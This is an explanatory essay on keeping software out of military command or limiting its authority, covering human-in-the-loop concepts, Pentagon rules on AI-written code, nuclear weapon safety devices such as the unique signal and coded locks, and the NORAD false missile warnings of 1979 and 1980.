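# Excluding software from military command and limiting its authority

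## What military command consists of and where software sits in it

Military command is a person's lawful authority over armed forces and the work of exercising it, which consists of finding out what is happening, deciding what to do, and making sure that others do it. Commanders once relied on scouts, maps and runners, but software now runs at nearly every point between the sensor that detects a threat and the weapon that a crew fires at it.

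Armed forces keep adding software because it works fast and around the clock. But it can be wrong in ways that nobody notices in time, and many people want a human to stay in charge of some actions, above all the use of nuclear weapons. Armed forces can restrict software in two ways. Exclusion keeps software, or one kind of software, out of a step of command. Bounding lets software take part but limits what it may do, where, for how long and with whose consent. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, a directive on weapons that can pick their own targets, contains a typical bound. The weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or get more input from its operator.

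### Command and control

Command and control, which soldiers shorten to C2, are different things. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes the distinction from Australian doctrine, which lists five elements of command: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower in the doctrine, an authority over part of what subordinates do, tied to carrying out orders. In ordinary use, the word also covers the means of carrying out orders, such as reports, displays, radio nets and procedures.

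Software is much better suited to control than to command, since a program can't bear responsibility or be court-martialed. Most disputes about software in command are about its role in decisions, because its output can determine what happens next regardless of who is formally responsible.

Hepworth and colleagues want to make more use of the distinction. Many participants in the debate on military robots call for "meaningful human control", but Hepworth and colleagues object that this phrase implies fairly simple machines with a person micromanaging them. They would rather have people command machines, roughly as officers command subordinates under "mission command", where the superior sets the intent, roles and constraints, then monitors progress, and leaves the method to the subordinates on the scene.

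The analogy to mission command is weaker than it sounds, because mission command rests on trust and a shared understanding of the purpose. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether a machine can meet its principles, and for several of them they themselves answer "Yes and No." A commander who gives up control of the method is still accountable for the result, but has no means to step in if the constraints turn out to be badly drawn.

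### The steps of command

A command function is any step through which a commander exercises authority, and eight of them are enough to describe most orders. Sensing gathers data on the situation, assessment interprets them, and planning produces options. Decision selects an option and authorises any force it requires. Authentication shows the receiver that the order is genuine and comes from someone entitled to give it. Transmission sends the order, and execution carries it out. Supervision runs alongside so that the commander can change or cancel an order after giving it.

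A shorter version is the observe-orient-decide-act loop of the American colonel John Boyd. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses it to place decision support, software that gives a person information, rankings or recommendations but can't itself start the action. Such software helps build a picture of the situation in the first two stages and ranks courses of action in the third. Boyd's loop has no separate stage for authentication or transmission. A lone pilot hardly needs them, but they matter a great deal in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state warns and orders its nuclear forces.

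### How far software has spread

The figures people quote most often concern combat aircraft. The National Academies' *Recognize the Pivotal Role of DoD Software Innovation* (2010) reports that software performed 8 percent of the F-4 fighter's functions in 1960, 45 percent of the F-16's in 1982 and 80 percent of the F-22's in 2000. The numbers come from *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Defense Software* (2000) by Hansen and Nesbit, who chaired the panel of Pentagon advisers and put the B-2 bomber of 1990 at 65 percent. They added that even flight was no longer possible without computers to help the pilot.

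These percentages are less reliable than they look. Hansen and Nesbit credit their table to a magazine and give no rule for counting functions. Its heading refers to functionality that *requires* software, which is a looser category than functions that software performs. Washington Technology's *Defense may have wasted $8 billion on bad software* (2004), which cites the same board, gives a figure of 10 percent for the F-4 instead of 8. Still, no plausible way of counting would reverse a trend that steep. The 2004 article also reports a Pentagon estimate that software accounted for about 40 percent of the department's budget for research, development, testing and evaluation.

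Lines of code are another rough measure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that during the development of the F-35, now the main new American fighter, Michael Sullivan of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, put its software at an estimated 24 million lines. That was roughly three times the F-22's total. Gizmodo, also drawing on GAO, gave nearly 10 million lines on board the F-35 and 5 million for the F-22. The two ratios don't match, so the counts must cover different things; the larger one presumably includes code on the ground. The National Academies found that the amount of code in service across the Department of Defense was growing more than tenfold every decade.

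More recent evidence concerns how much aircraft depend on software. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (June 2026) reports that the share of time in which American F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 percent in fiscal year 2025. Air Force officials blamed the latest drop partly on software delays, which had led the programme to accept new aircraft that were not fit for any mission. They also blamed scarce parts and corrosion work, so software explains only some of the decline. But an air force that can't use a finished jet until its software arrives has very little room to exclude software from it.

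### Code that AI writes

Programmers now get some of their code from artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular from machine learning: software whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules. The Pentagon's rules for this practice are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.)

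Under the instruction, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functionality. AI-generated code counts as "unverified input", and developers stay fully accountable for it. It must pass the same or similar review and testing as human-written code, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

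Software in the research and prototype budget categories falls outside the instruction until it moves into acquisition or operational use, and any part of the department may ask for an exception. The glossary does not define "safety-critical", so what the rule covers depends on how each programme interprets the term, perhaps with help from other standards.

A bigger limit is that people review the AI tool's code while they are building the software. That review doesn't determine whether a person must approve the finished program's use of a weapon, so a program could pass every review and still act without anyone's consent once it is running.

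It is hard to tell how serious the review will be. Code.mil, a Pentagon site with guidance for programmers, warns that generative AI brings new kinds of error and shifts engineers "from creators to reviewers", and reading someone else's code closely is tedious. In GovCIO's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, Leroy Mrozowski of the Naval Surface Warfare Center at Dahlgren reports that his teams reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it reaches production. That is encouraging, but it is one centre's own estimate, and it would matter more to know how many faults are in the 30 percent they keep.

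Command-and-control systems also depend on code that the Pentagon did not write. A system may run on Linux, a free operating system that outside programmers maintain, with hundreds of volunteer-run packages above it and the hardware makers' own code below. According to War on the Rocks, nobody along this chain records which lines a person wrote and which an AI tool produced. The instruction calls for an inventory of every third-party component, but an inventory names the packages without showing who or what wrote each line. A ban on AI-written code in command systems would therefore be very hard to check.

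But the instruction also calls for programmers to treat software as "never done", release it often, and automate as much of the testing as they can. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* finds that weapon programmes are making more use of modern software methods. Anyone who wants to limit what a program may do therefore has to keep checking the limit, because the program may have changed since it was last tested.

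### One order, from radar contact to weapon release

Suppose an unknown aircraft is flying towards a defended border. Procedures differ between countries, but the division of labour is typical.

Sensing starts with the radar, which sends out pulses and receives echoes from everything in the way, including hills, rain and birds. Software filters the echoes, and when several in a row line up it opens a "track", a symbol with a position, a height and a speed. The operator sees the symbol and can drop the track or change the settings, but she rarely looks at raw echoes. The engineers who chose a filtering threshold years earlier have therefore partly determined what appears on her screen.

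In the next step, assessment, software sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, compares the track with flight plans, and proposes a label such as friendly, unknown or hostile. An identification officer confirms or changes the label, and may try to contact the aircraft by radio. For planning, software works out which fighters could reach the intruder, how soon and with how much fuel to spare, and ranks them for a controller, who chooses one.

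A commander with the authority to order an attack makes the decision, weighing the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when force is permitted) and the chance of a mistake. This step requires no software. But apart from an occasional radio call, nearly everything the commander knows about the aircraft has come through the software used in the earlier steps.

The order then has to reach the fighter pilot, who must be able to tell that it is genuine. People can authenticate it by hand, with a challenge and a reply from a printed table, or rely on encryption equipment that accepts only messages with the right key. Software formats and encrypts the message and routes it over a data link, and a controller may also read it out by voice. The pilot then acknowledges the order.

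During execution, the pilot flies the interception, though in a modern jet the pilot's stick movements are requests to a flight computer, which moves the control surfaces. The fire-control computer calculates whether the target is in range and displays the result. The pilot arms a missile and presses the release button, which usually sends a request to another computer that checks the weapon's state and switches on the current that launches it. The missile's guidance software then steers it, and the pilot may or may not be able to call it off.

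People confirm an identity, choose a fighter, give the order, accept it and press a button. At almost every one of these points, software has prepared what the person sees, and it also carries out what the person chooses.

### In the loop, on the loop

When a human is in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. For example, a pilot's missile does not launch until the pilot presses the release button. A system with a human on the loop acts unless a supervising person stops it. Once the crew has switched a ship's defensive gun to automatic, it fires at an incoming missile unless an operator halts it.

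The gun in that mode also fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, which Hepworth and colleagues quote from the Pentagon directive as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The supervisor's presence doesn't change this, because the gun can fire without further action by the supervisor.

Software authority is the degree to which software can cause an action without a person being able to check and stop it. It is a more useful notion than either phrase, because neither settles how much power the software has. Software authority depends largely on how much time a person has to intervene. The National Academies noted that modern systems can put a decision into effect electronically at once, which helps a force act faster than its enemy but also means that a failure can run its course before anyone has had time to decide anything.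 An officer with ten minutes to press a stop button has real control over a system, but an officer with two seconds has almost none, even though the organisation chart looks the same.

Even with plenty of time, a person can fail as a check because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A driver shows this bias by following the satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign. In the interception above, an identification officer would show it by seeing the label "hostile" and giving too little weight to a radio reply that fits a lost airliner. Wood and colleagues list automation bias among the common objections to decision support, along with action bias, the tendency to act when waiting would be wiser. Both make a human in the loop a weaker check, even when the rules and equipment stay the same.

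### Three meanings of "excluding software"

People who call for keeping software out of command can mean at least three different things, so they may disagree even when they use the same words.

In the strictest sense, excluding software means that there is none in the path. Some part of the chain, such as the circuit that arms a weapon, works by purely mechanical or electrical means, so that no faulty or hacked program can complete the action alone. An inspector can check this by examining the hardware, which is a great advantage, but the method can cover only a little of the system. In the interception, one could in principle run a plain wire from the release button to the missile, but one couldn't take software out of the radar picture or, if Hansen and Nesbit are right about flight itself, out of the aircraft. Removing a program after people have built their work around it also takes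 a project of its own.

A looser meaning of exclusion allows software in the path but doesn't let it make decisions. Computers may detect, display, encrypt and carry information, so long as a person makes the choice. Promises about human control over nuclear launch generally belong here. It is hard to tell where describing ends and deciding begins. Hepworth and colleagues describe a system that only merges sensor data into a common picture for commanders. It recommends nothing, but it still influences what they think and so, possibly, what they decide. They fairly add that the same is true of any information given to a commander. That reply works better for a paper map than for a system that discards most of what its sensors pick up before a person sees any of it. People can adopt such a rule sincerely and still allow software a great deal of influence.

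The third meaning allows rule-based software but no machine learning. Wood and colleagues trace the difference through the history of decision support, which relied from the 1970s on intricate handwritten decision trees and has recently moved to training on data. An engineer can in principle follow the written rules to find out why a program labelled a track "hostile". A trained system may label tracks better, but its output depends on a mass of fitted numbers, and nobody can read the reasons from them in the same way.

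This version depends heavily on how AI is defined. Wood and colleagues adopt a definition that requires an AI system to be able to learn from data and improve its own behaviour. Hepworth and colleagues quote a broader Pentagon definition, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set. A hand-written decision tree from the 1970s arguably counts as AI under the Pentagon's definition but clearly doesn't under the other, so two governments could both promise to keep "AI" out of a command function and mean different things. Wood and colleagues conclude that people should stop debating "AI" and name the particular system and its use, which seems right at least for anyone drafting a ban.

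A ban on machine learning does not reduce the authority software has. An automatic gun can run entirely on written rules and still fire before anyone reacts. Programmers can also now ask an AI tool to write those rules. The finished program then contains no machine learning, even though machine learning produced it, and the main safeguard is human review of the code.

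## Nuclear weapon safety devices: a firing path kept out of software's reach

Nuclear weapons come closest to the strictest kind of exclusion, because engineers keep software out of the last part of the firing path. Aircraft accidents prompted this design more than computers did. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. The break-up damaged or operated three of the four safety mechanisms in the bomb that came down by parachute. A single low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", stopped the firing signal from reaching the explosives.

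In March 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for atomic weapons, set limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation for weapons across the American stockpile. The limit was one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and operation, and one in a million in "abnormal environments", such as a burning aircraft or a sinking submarine. Earlier figures for the acceptable risk had ranged from one in a million to one in twenty thousand.

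Walske did not specify how to meet the limits, and checking them by experiment would be impractical because it could take a million bomber crashes. Designers needed a few parts whose behaviour in a wreck they could predict from basic physics, so that safety would depend much less on how everything else behaved.

### Barriers, strong links and weak links

*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) gives three design principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. It comes from Sandia National Laboratories, the American laboratory that produced most of the published work on these devices.

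Isolation means that engineers enclose the parts that can set off the weapon in an "exclusion region", behind a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy. The weapon still has to work when someone orders its use, so the barrier includes strong links, rugged switches that block electrical energy until they receive the right input. Incompatibility means that designers choose an input that an accident is very unlikely to produce.

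No switch survives every fire, so inoperability is meant to keep the weapon from firing if a strong link fails. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, explains that designers place weak links inside the barrier. These are parts that the weapon can't fire without and that break first in an accident. One example would be a capacitor that stops holding a charge when it gets too hot. The weak link must fail before the strong link melts, so it helps if both are exposed to roughly the same heat.

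*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992), a report by two Sandia engineers, describes two separate safety subsystems in modern designs. One usually responds to human intent and the other to the weapon's trajectory, such as the acceleration of a missile or the free fall of a bomb. Designers aim for each subsystem to fail in fewer than one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 accidents. Multiplying one in 1,000 by one in 1,000 gives Walske's one in a million, but only if the two failures are independent, which they would not be if a fire could defeat both subsystems in the same way.

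The stockpile lagged behind the theory for a long time. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) traces the devices back to "separables", weapons that crews kept in separate parts until they were needed. A summary of that paper by The President and the Bomb, a document archive, notes that many early weapons had no strong links and no room to add any. More than twenty years after Walske set his limits, one nuclear missile, the SRAM-A, was temporarily removed from alert bombers because of safety concerns, according to a panel report to the 101st US Congress (1989–90).

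### The unique signal

The intent strong link needs an input that signals a person's intent to detonate the weapon and that an accident won't produce. In the early 1970s, Sandia's engineers considered reserving one electrical waveform and forbidding its use in any other device. They dropped the idea because they would have had to police every component in the weapon system and couldn't find a waveform that no designer would ever want.

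They settled on a sequence called the unique signal. For a strong link that allows only one try, it consists of 24 events, each either type A or type B. Spray and Cooper compare it to a maze with two paths at every junction and no way to turn back. Each correct event advances the mechanism in the strong link by one step, and a wrong event locks it in a safe condition. In a typical design, the mechanism carries the pattern as a row of steel teeth, so the final comparison is mechanical and uses no software that could be corrupted.

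An A might be a short electrical pulse and a B a long one, or they might be a push and a pull on a stiff cable. An accident can easily produce either one. The engineers don't try to prevent this and rely entirely on the order of the As and Bs.

The pattern is usually unclassified and never changes. It resembles a password, but it guards against accidental signals, such as those from a short circuit, rather than against someone trying to guess it.

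### What the odds assume

If a damaged circuit produces As and Bs at random, the probability that it produces one particular sequence of 24 is

(1/2)^24 = 1/16,777,216, or about 6 in 100 million.

This calculation assumes that each event is as likely to be an A as a B, and that each is independent of those before it. Both assumptions hold for coin tosses, but both may fail in a burning aircraft, because its wiring and programs favour some outcomes in ways that nobody has measured. Spray and Cooper therefore look for patterns that stay improbable even when the assumptions fail.

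A pattern of 23 As followed by one B would be a bad choice. A fair coin would produce it once in 16.8 million tries, as often as any other pattern of that length. But if damage makes an A come up 23 times out of 24, the probability is (23/24)^23 × (1/24), which is about 1.6 percent, or one in 64.

A pattern with 12 of each type removes that weakness. If the chance of an A is p, the probability of the whole pattern is p^12 × (1 − p)^12, which is largest when p is one half. Any bias towards A or B therefore makes an accidental match less likely, so the coin-toss figure is the maximum probability.

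That still assumes independence. An alternating pattern, ABABAB and so on, also has 12 of each, yet a live wire swinging between two contacts could produce it almost every time. The designers therefore balance the pairs as well. In Spray and Cooper's example of a good pattern, A follows A six times, B follows A six times, B follows B six times and A follows B five times. Their formula for the worst source that is influenced only by the event just before gives

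(6/12)^6 × (6/12)^6 × (5/11)^5 × (6/11)^6,

or about one in 8 million. (It leaves out the first event, which would change the answer by a factor of two.)

There is no such upper limit for a source with a longer memory, so the engineers rely on rules from experience: no more than four identical events in a row, no repeating cycle, and no symmetry from end to end. Spray and Cooper admit that the choice of 24 events is partly a judgement, and that their formula shouldn't count as an absolute measure of the risk. They leave a margin of a factor of 100 to 1,000 for unnoticed weaknesses, which seems sensible when the threat is, in their words, "unknown and unknowable".

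The accident record can't settle how reliable these safety devices are. Elliott, in a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes that dozens of accidents with American nuclear weapons have not produced even a partial nuclear detonation. That is somewhat reassuring, but if each of 40 accidents had carried a 2 percent chance of a detonation, there would still have been about a 45 percent chance of no detonation in any of them. A clean record of that length doesn't show whether the risk per accident was one in fifty or one in a million. Some of the accidents also happened before strong links existed, so they didn't test those devices.

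### Why the pattern stays out of the computer

A good deal of wiring and several computers may lie between the cockpit and the bomb. Proving how all this equipment would behave in a crash would be prohibitively expensive, and engineers would have to start again after every modification. The unique signal makes this proof unnecessary, provided that the equipment in between only passes events along. Spray and Cooper require that equipment to carry each event separately, store no information about the correct pattern, and treat every event the same way.

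If a designer ignored this and stored the pattern in a flight computer, one wrong memory address could send all 24 events in the right order. The probability of sending the pattern by accident would then be that of a single misdirected fetch, rather than one in 16.8 million.

Partial knowledge of the pattern is also dangerous. A program that corrected garbled events by looking up what should come next would turn electrical noise into the right sequence and filter out the errors that ought to lock the strong link. Spray and Cooper test for this by asking what would have to change if the weapon used a different pattern. Any part between the operator's device and the strong link that would need changing has the pattern stored in it.

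They would keep the pattern in a separate object, such as a memory plug, a tape cassette or a bar code, which the operator inserts only when the weapon is to be used. Software may read out the events one at a time and translate each into another format. This exclusion is fairly modest, since computers can stay in the path to the strong link, but they never have enough information to open it.

Even in 1992 some systems in service didn't follow the method. A strong link that can reset after a wrong event needs a longer pattern, because a fault can cause repeated attempts. One such device used 47 events. To make entry easier, its designers let crews type eight characters on a keyboard and had a program expand them into the full pattern. The 47 two-way events allow about 141 trillion sequences, but the eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion. The program also contained information about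 how the pattern was arranged. The pair formula gives a worst case of one in four when applied to the keystrokes.

Another design stored the signal in the bomb until release, so that a crew could cancel and fly home with the bomb. In *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals*, Cooper accepts that such storage can be safe if engineers handle it properly, but warns of "a false sense of complacency" if they don't. A later report from Sandia National Laboratories (2002) still listed ill-advised departures from the method that could seriously degrade safety. Each of these shortcuts made the weapon easier to use, and the pressure to make weapons easier to use persists.

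### Coded locks and the two-person rule

A strong link with a published pattern does little to stop a thief or a rogue officer who has the right equipment. The permissive action link deals with that threat by blocking use of the weapon until someone enters the correct code. Elliott traces most such control systems to political concerns, including concerns about American weapons stationed in countries that might become unstable.

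The earliest versions were mechanical combination locks. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the first electromechanical type used a four-digit code, and the United States had retired or replaced most devices of this type by 1987. A four-digit code has only 10,000 combinations, so anyone with enough time could try them all unless something else stopped the attempts. Because the code must be secret, people and equipment have to store, distribute and change it. That work involves software, which a fixed row of steel teeth does not need.

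The two-person rule guards against a lone insider. A US Air Force instruction requires units to mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present for any task, so that no one person can carry out an incorrect or unauthorised procedure on a weapon. Both must be certified under a programme that screens people for reliability. The rule makes sabotage much harder, but two people who conspire can defeat it, and two people with the same bad training may make the same mistake.

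### Where software enters, and what the rules demand

Software handles codes, runs launch control systems and connects an aircraft's controls to its bombs. The Department of the Air Force manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) covers programs that handle data for these purposes, from targeting to making a weapon safe. In the manual, "critical signals" are the actions and messages that ready a weapon or make it safe again. Those that ready a weapon must begin with a deliberate act by an authorised person.

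The rules make it harder to arm a weapon than to disarm it. Software must receive two distinct human affirmations that nobody can give by accident before it issues the final, irreversible signal to launch a missile or release a bomb. A single action withdraws consent, and the command to make the weapon safe takes priority over every other message. Designers should also avoid systems that prepare a weapon automatically unless an operator stops them, since these put a human merely on the loop. But software may send the final signal automatically if the crew consented earlier in the sequence, so the person in the loop may have acted some time before the release.

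The manual is less strict about the unique signal than Spray and Cooper were. It bans the pattern from source code and configuration files "in a directly usable form". Software may assemble the signal only after an operator acts, and must overwrite it in memory after sending it. Spray and Cooper wanted no more than one event in the channel at any moment. A program that assembles the signal presumably holds all of it briefly, and during that time safety depends on the program being correct.

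For any program that can start or alter a critical signal, the manual says a separate organisation should carry out a "nuclear safety cross-check analysis", which looks for deliberate sabotage as well as mistakes. The checkers can't belong to the same company as the programmers and must not share test methods with the programmers. They should rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with the version delivered. The programmers may not hire a former checker for at least three years. When they buy the tools that translate their code, they must also hide the purpose from the seller.

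The program must not be able to modify its own instructions, and its source code should be easy to audit, even if another program generated it. An AI tool could draft code that meets these conditions, but a machine-learning model in the finished program would be much harder to audit.

The manual has gaps. Programmers may do the retesting themselves when a change affects only neighbouring software, and a project that can't meet a requirement may apply for a deviation. The manual also doesn't treat a weapon's failure to fire as a safety problem in itself. Preventing that failure is the other half of the designers' brief, which *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) sums up as "always" working when needed and "never" by accident. In June 2025 the Air Force's safety staff were rewriting the manual, and *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design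 Criteria* (Air Force Materiel Command, 2025) gave later that year as the expected publication date.

### A valid order on false information

No part of this system checks whether an order to use the weapon rests on true information. The Pentagon's safety standards, as the manual quotes them, call for measures against deliberate arming, launch or release "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". Suppose a president gives such an order because of a false attack warning. The codes are genuine, both members of the launch crew confirm them, and every signal arrives in the correct order. The strong links then close as designed, and a longer pattern or a better lock would not prevent it.

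The two-person rule doesn't help much here either, because the crew can verify that the order is authentic but can't independently check whether an attack is under way.

For aircraft, software could also affect targeting before the order reaches the weapon. The manual exempts mission-planning software from nuclear safety certification, on the grounds that the operator establishes human intent by entering the target data. A planning program could therefore propose the wrong target, and once an operator had entered it, the certified software would treat it as human intent.

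## The false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980: software kept, people placed around it

A president deciding whether to order a nuclear strike depends on a warning system that can't run without software. In 1979 and 1980 the American system showed Soviet missile attacks that weren't happening. The armed forces repaired the computers and kept using them, relying on people to compare the screens with other evidence. Declassified records show fairly well how this worked.

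### From the sensors to the president

The warnings came through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command with its centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the system at the time. Infrared satellites watched for the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars tracked missiles in flight. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, its backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers.

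The satellites and one type of radar built to spot missiles launched from submarines also sent their data straight to all four posts. Data from every other sensor went only to NORAD. SAC therefore had to rely on NORAD's computers to pass on data from the radars that would track missiles from Soviet territory.

Officers judged warnings in conference calls at three levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at something unusual. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and took the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but by October 1980 nobody had called one.

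Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, roughly one every four days, about detections that might have threatened North America. None was an attack, so an officer who assumed each alarm was false would always have been right. That assumption is useful when the computers are wrong, but it could be disastrous in a real attack.

### 9 November 1979: test data on the live screens

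On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. Operators had seen false warnings before, but Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that this one had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It looked convincing because NORAD was testing new warning software, and test data simulating such a strike had got into the live display.

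The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that the simulated attack came from software under test and moved to the live display for reasons nobody could explain, so it calls the popular story that someone loaded the wrong tape a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of work that his investigators couldn't reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but didn't get the money.

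In a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter how officers recognised that the warning was false. The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers there and at SAC had noticed signs that didn't fit a real attack. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars had picked up no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 of them on the way. The conference ruled the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment, perhaps because it counts from a different moment.

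Meanwhile ten fighters had taken off, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would run a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defense secretary was on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown's version is probably the better one, because although he had every reason to play the incident down, he was writing a top-secret memo to a president who could easily have checked.

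Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later defense secretary, wrote that a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. Brzezinski heard that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, and then that there were 2,200. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that other sensors showed nothing. Gates dated this to November 1979, but he had heard the story second-hand, and both the hour and the numbers fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 at least as well.

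The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the November alarm in the press and complained to Carter in a message that Secretary of State Vance passed on (Vance 1979). Brezhnev wanted such errors ruled out, "not 99 but all 100 per cent". No warning system can meet that standard, and the United States didn't promise to meet it in its reply.

### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

The next failure was in the last part of the path, between NORAD's computers and the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip failed in the minicomputer that assembled these messages and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200.

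NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false numbers. Its staff could not see what their computers were sending to everyone else.

A six-second false warning on 28 May led to no alert. The serious alarm came on 3 June, and Brown gave Carter the sequence in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more, with the count quickly reaching 200. SAC called NORAD, which saw nothing, but within two minutes SAC had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as its procedures required even when the data were doubtful. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down and stayed on board. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's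 display showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.

By then every command post was convinced that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and each command post was seeing something different.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But under the procedures, calling that conference also set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's flying command post prepared for take-off, left after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. In Washington, the president's emergency aircraft taxied into position before an officer told its crew to hold, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski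 (1980) circulated.

None of these aircraft could start a war by taking off, and SAC had good reason to move early, since bombers caught on the ground would be lost. But a faulty chip had set them moving even though hardly anyone believed the numbers it produced. People gave every order, but the checklists left them little to decide. Software can therefore gain authority through procedures that dictate how people respond to its output, as well as through a direct connection to equipment.

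On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false numbers appeared again. Programmers had added a software trap after the first alarm to catch this error, but it didn't stop the false data from going out. SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this time officers did not escalate to a threat assessment conference. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

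### The audit and the repairs

Newspapers blamed a chip that cost 46 cents. The chip was the likely cause, though Brown told Carter in July that NORAD couldn't make it fail again in tests. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) blamed the false alerts on mistakes in procedure and on software that didn't adequately check outgoing messages. That conclusion was more useful because chips will always fail sometimes, but someone had decided to test the lines with a message that was one wrong digit away from a report of nuclear attack.

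To prevent another false alarm like that of 9 November, the Air Force spent $16 million on a test site outside Cheyenne Mountain, with equipment that worked like the live system. Programmers could now run a simulated war without connecting to the real screens. The site was essentially the separate test computer that NORAD had failed to get funds for.

After the June failures, NORAD first changed the line-check message to an ordinary communications test with no space for missile numbers. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sending computer calculates a short number from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message was altered on the way. The check can't catch an error that was present before the sender calculated the number, so NORAD also installed programs that followed each message through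 its preparation and compared what went out with what had come in.

Other changes helped people catch false warnings. A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending, and its commander now had to release every outgoing warning. The command centres kept a voice line open so that officers could override a false display at once. SAC also changed its rule for readying bombers. According to Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, it would now wait until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors' own data supported it. The new rule would have delayed SAC's response to a real attack somewhat, but it kept crews from starting their engines every time a stray digit appeared.

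GAO expected these steps to prevent a repeat of the same failures, but accepted that sensors would still produce false indications. It was much more critical of the system as a whole, which had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions and was five years behind schedule. The Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had made NORAD use standard military computers that didn't suit its work, and had split the system's management among too many offices. Hart and Goldwater had blamed slow procurement rules for the outdated equipment. GAO found no link between those rules and the failures.

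### Brown's assurance

In *False Missile Alerts*, a memo on how to answer public questions, Brown (1980) told Carter that the automated parts of the system might mislead from time to time, even after the repairs. He was confident that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert, and said there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. A month later he warned Carter to be prepared for another false alert from an unrelated malfunction.

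His first report on the June alarms had been gloomier. He had told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that people who had experienced repeated false alarms might ignore a real one.

The evidence did not justify saying there was "no chance". People did catch each error, but circumstances made that easier. The June numbers were almost absurd, the real sensors were working and showed no attack, and there was no acute crisis with Moscow. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the outcome might have been worse if a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation had come at the same moment. Officers might then have launched the bombers. Crews can turn bombers round, but Soviet officers watching them take off might have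 taken this for an attack. When reporters asked whether this could start a chain reaction, a US defence official could say only that he or she hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good.

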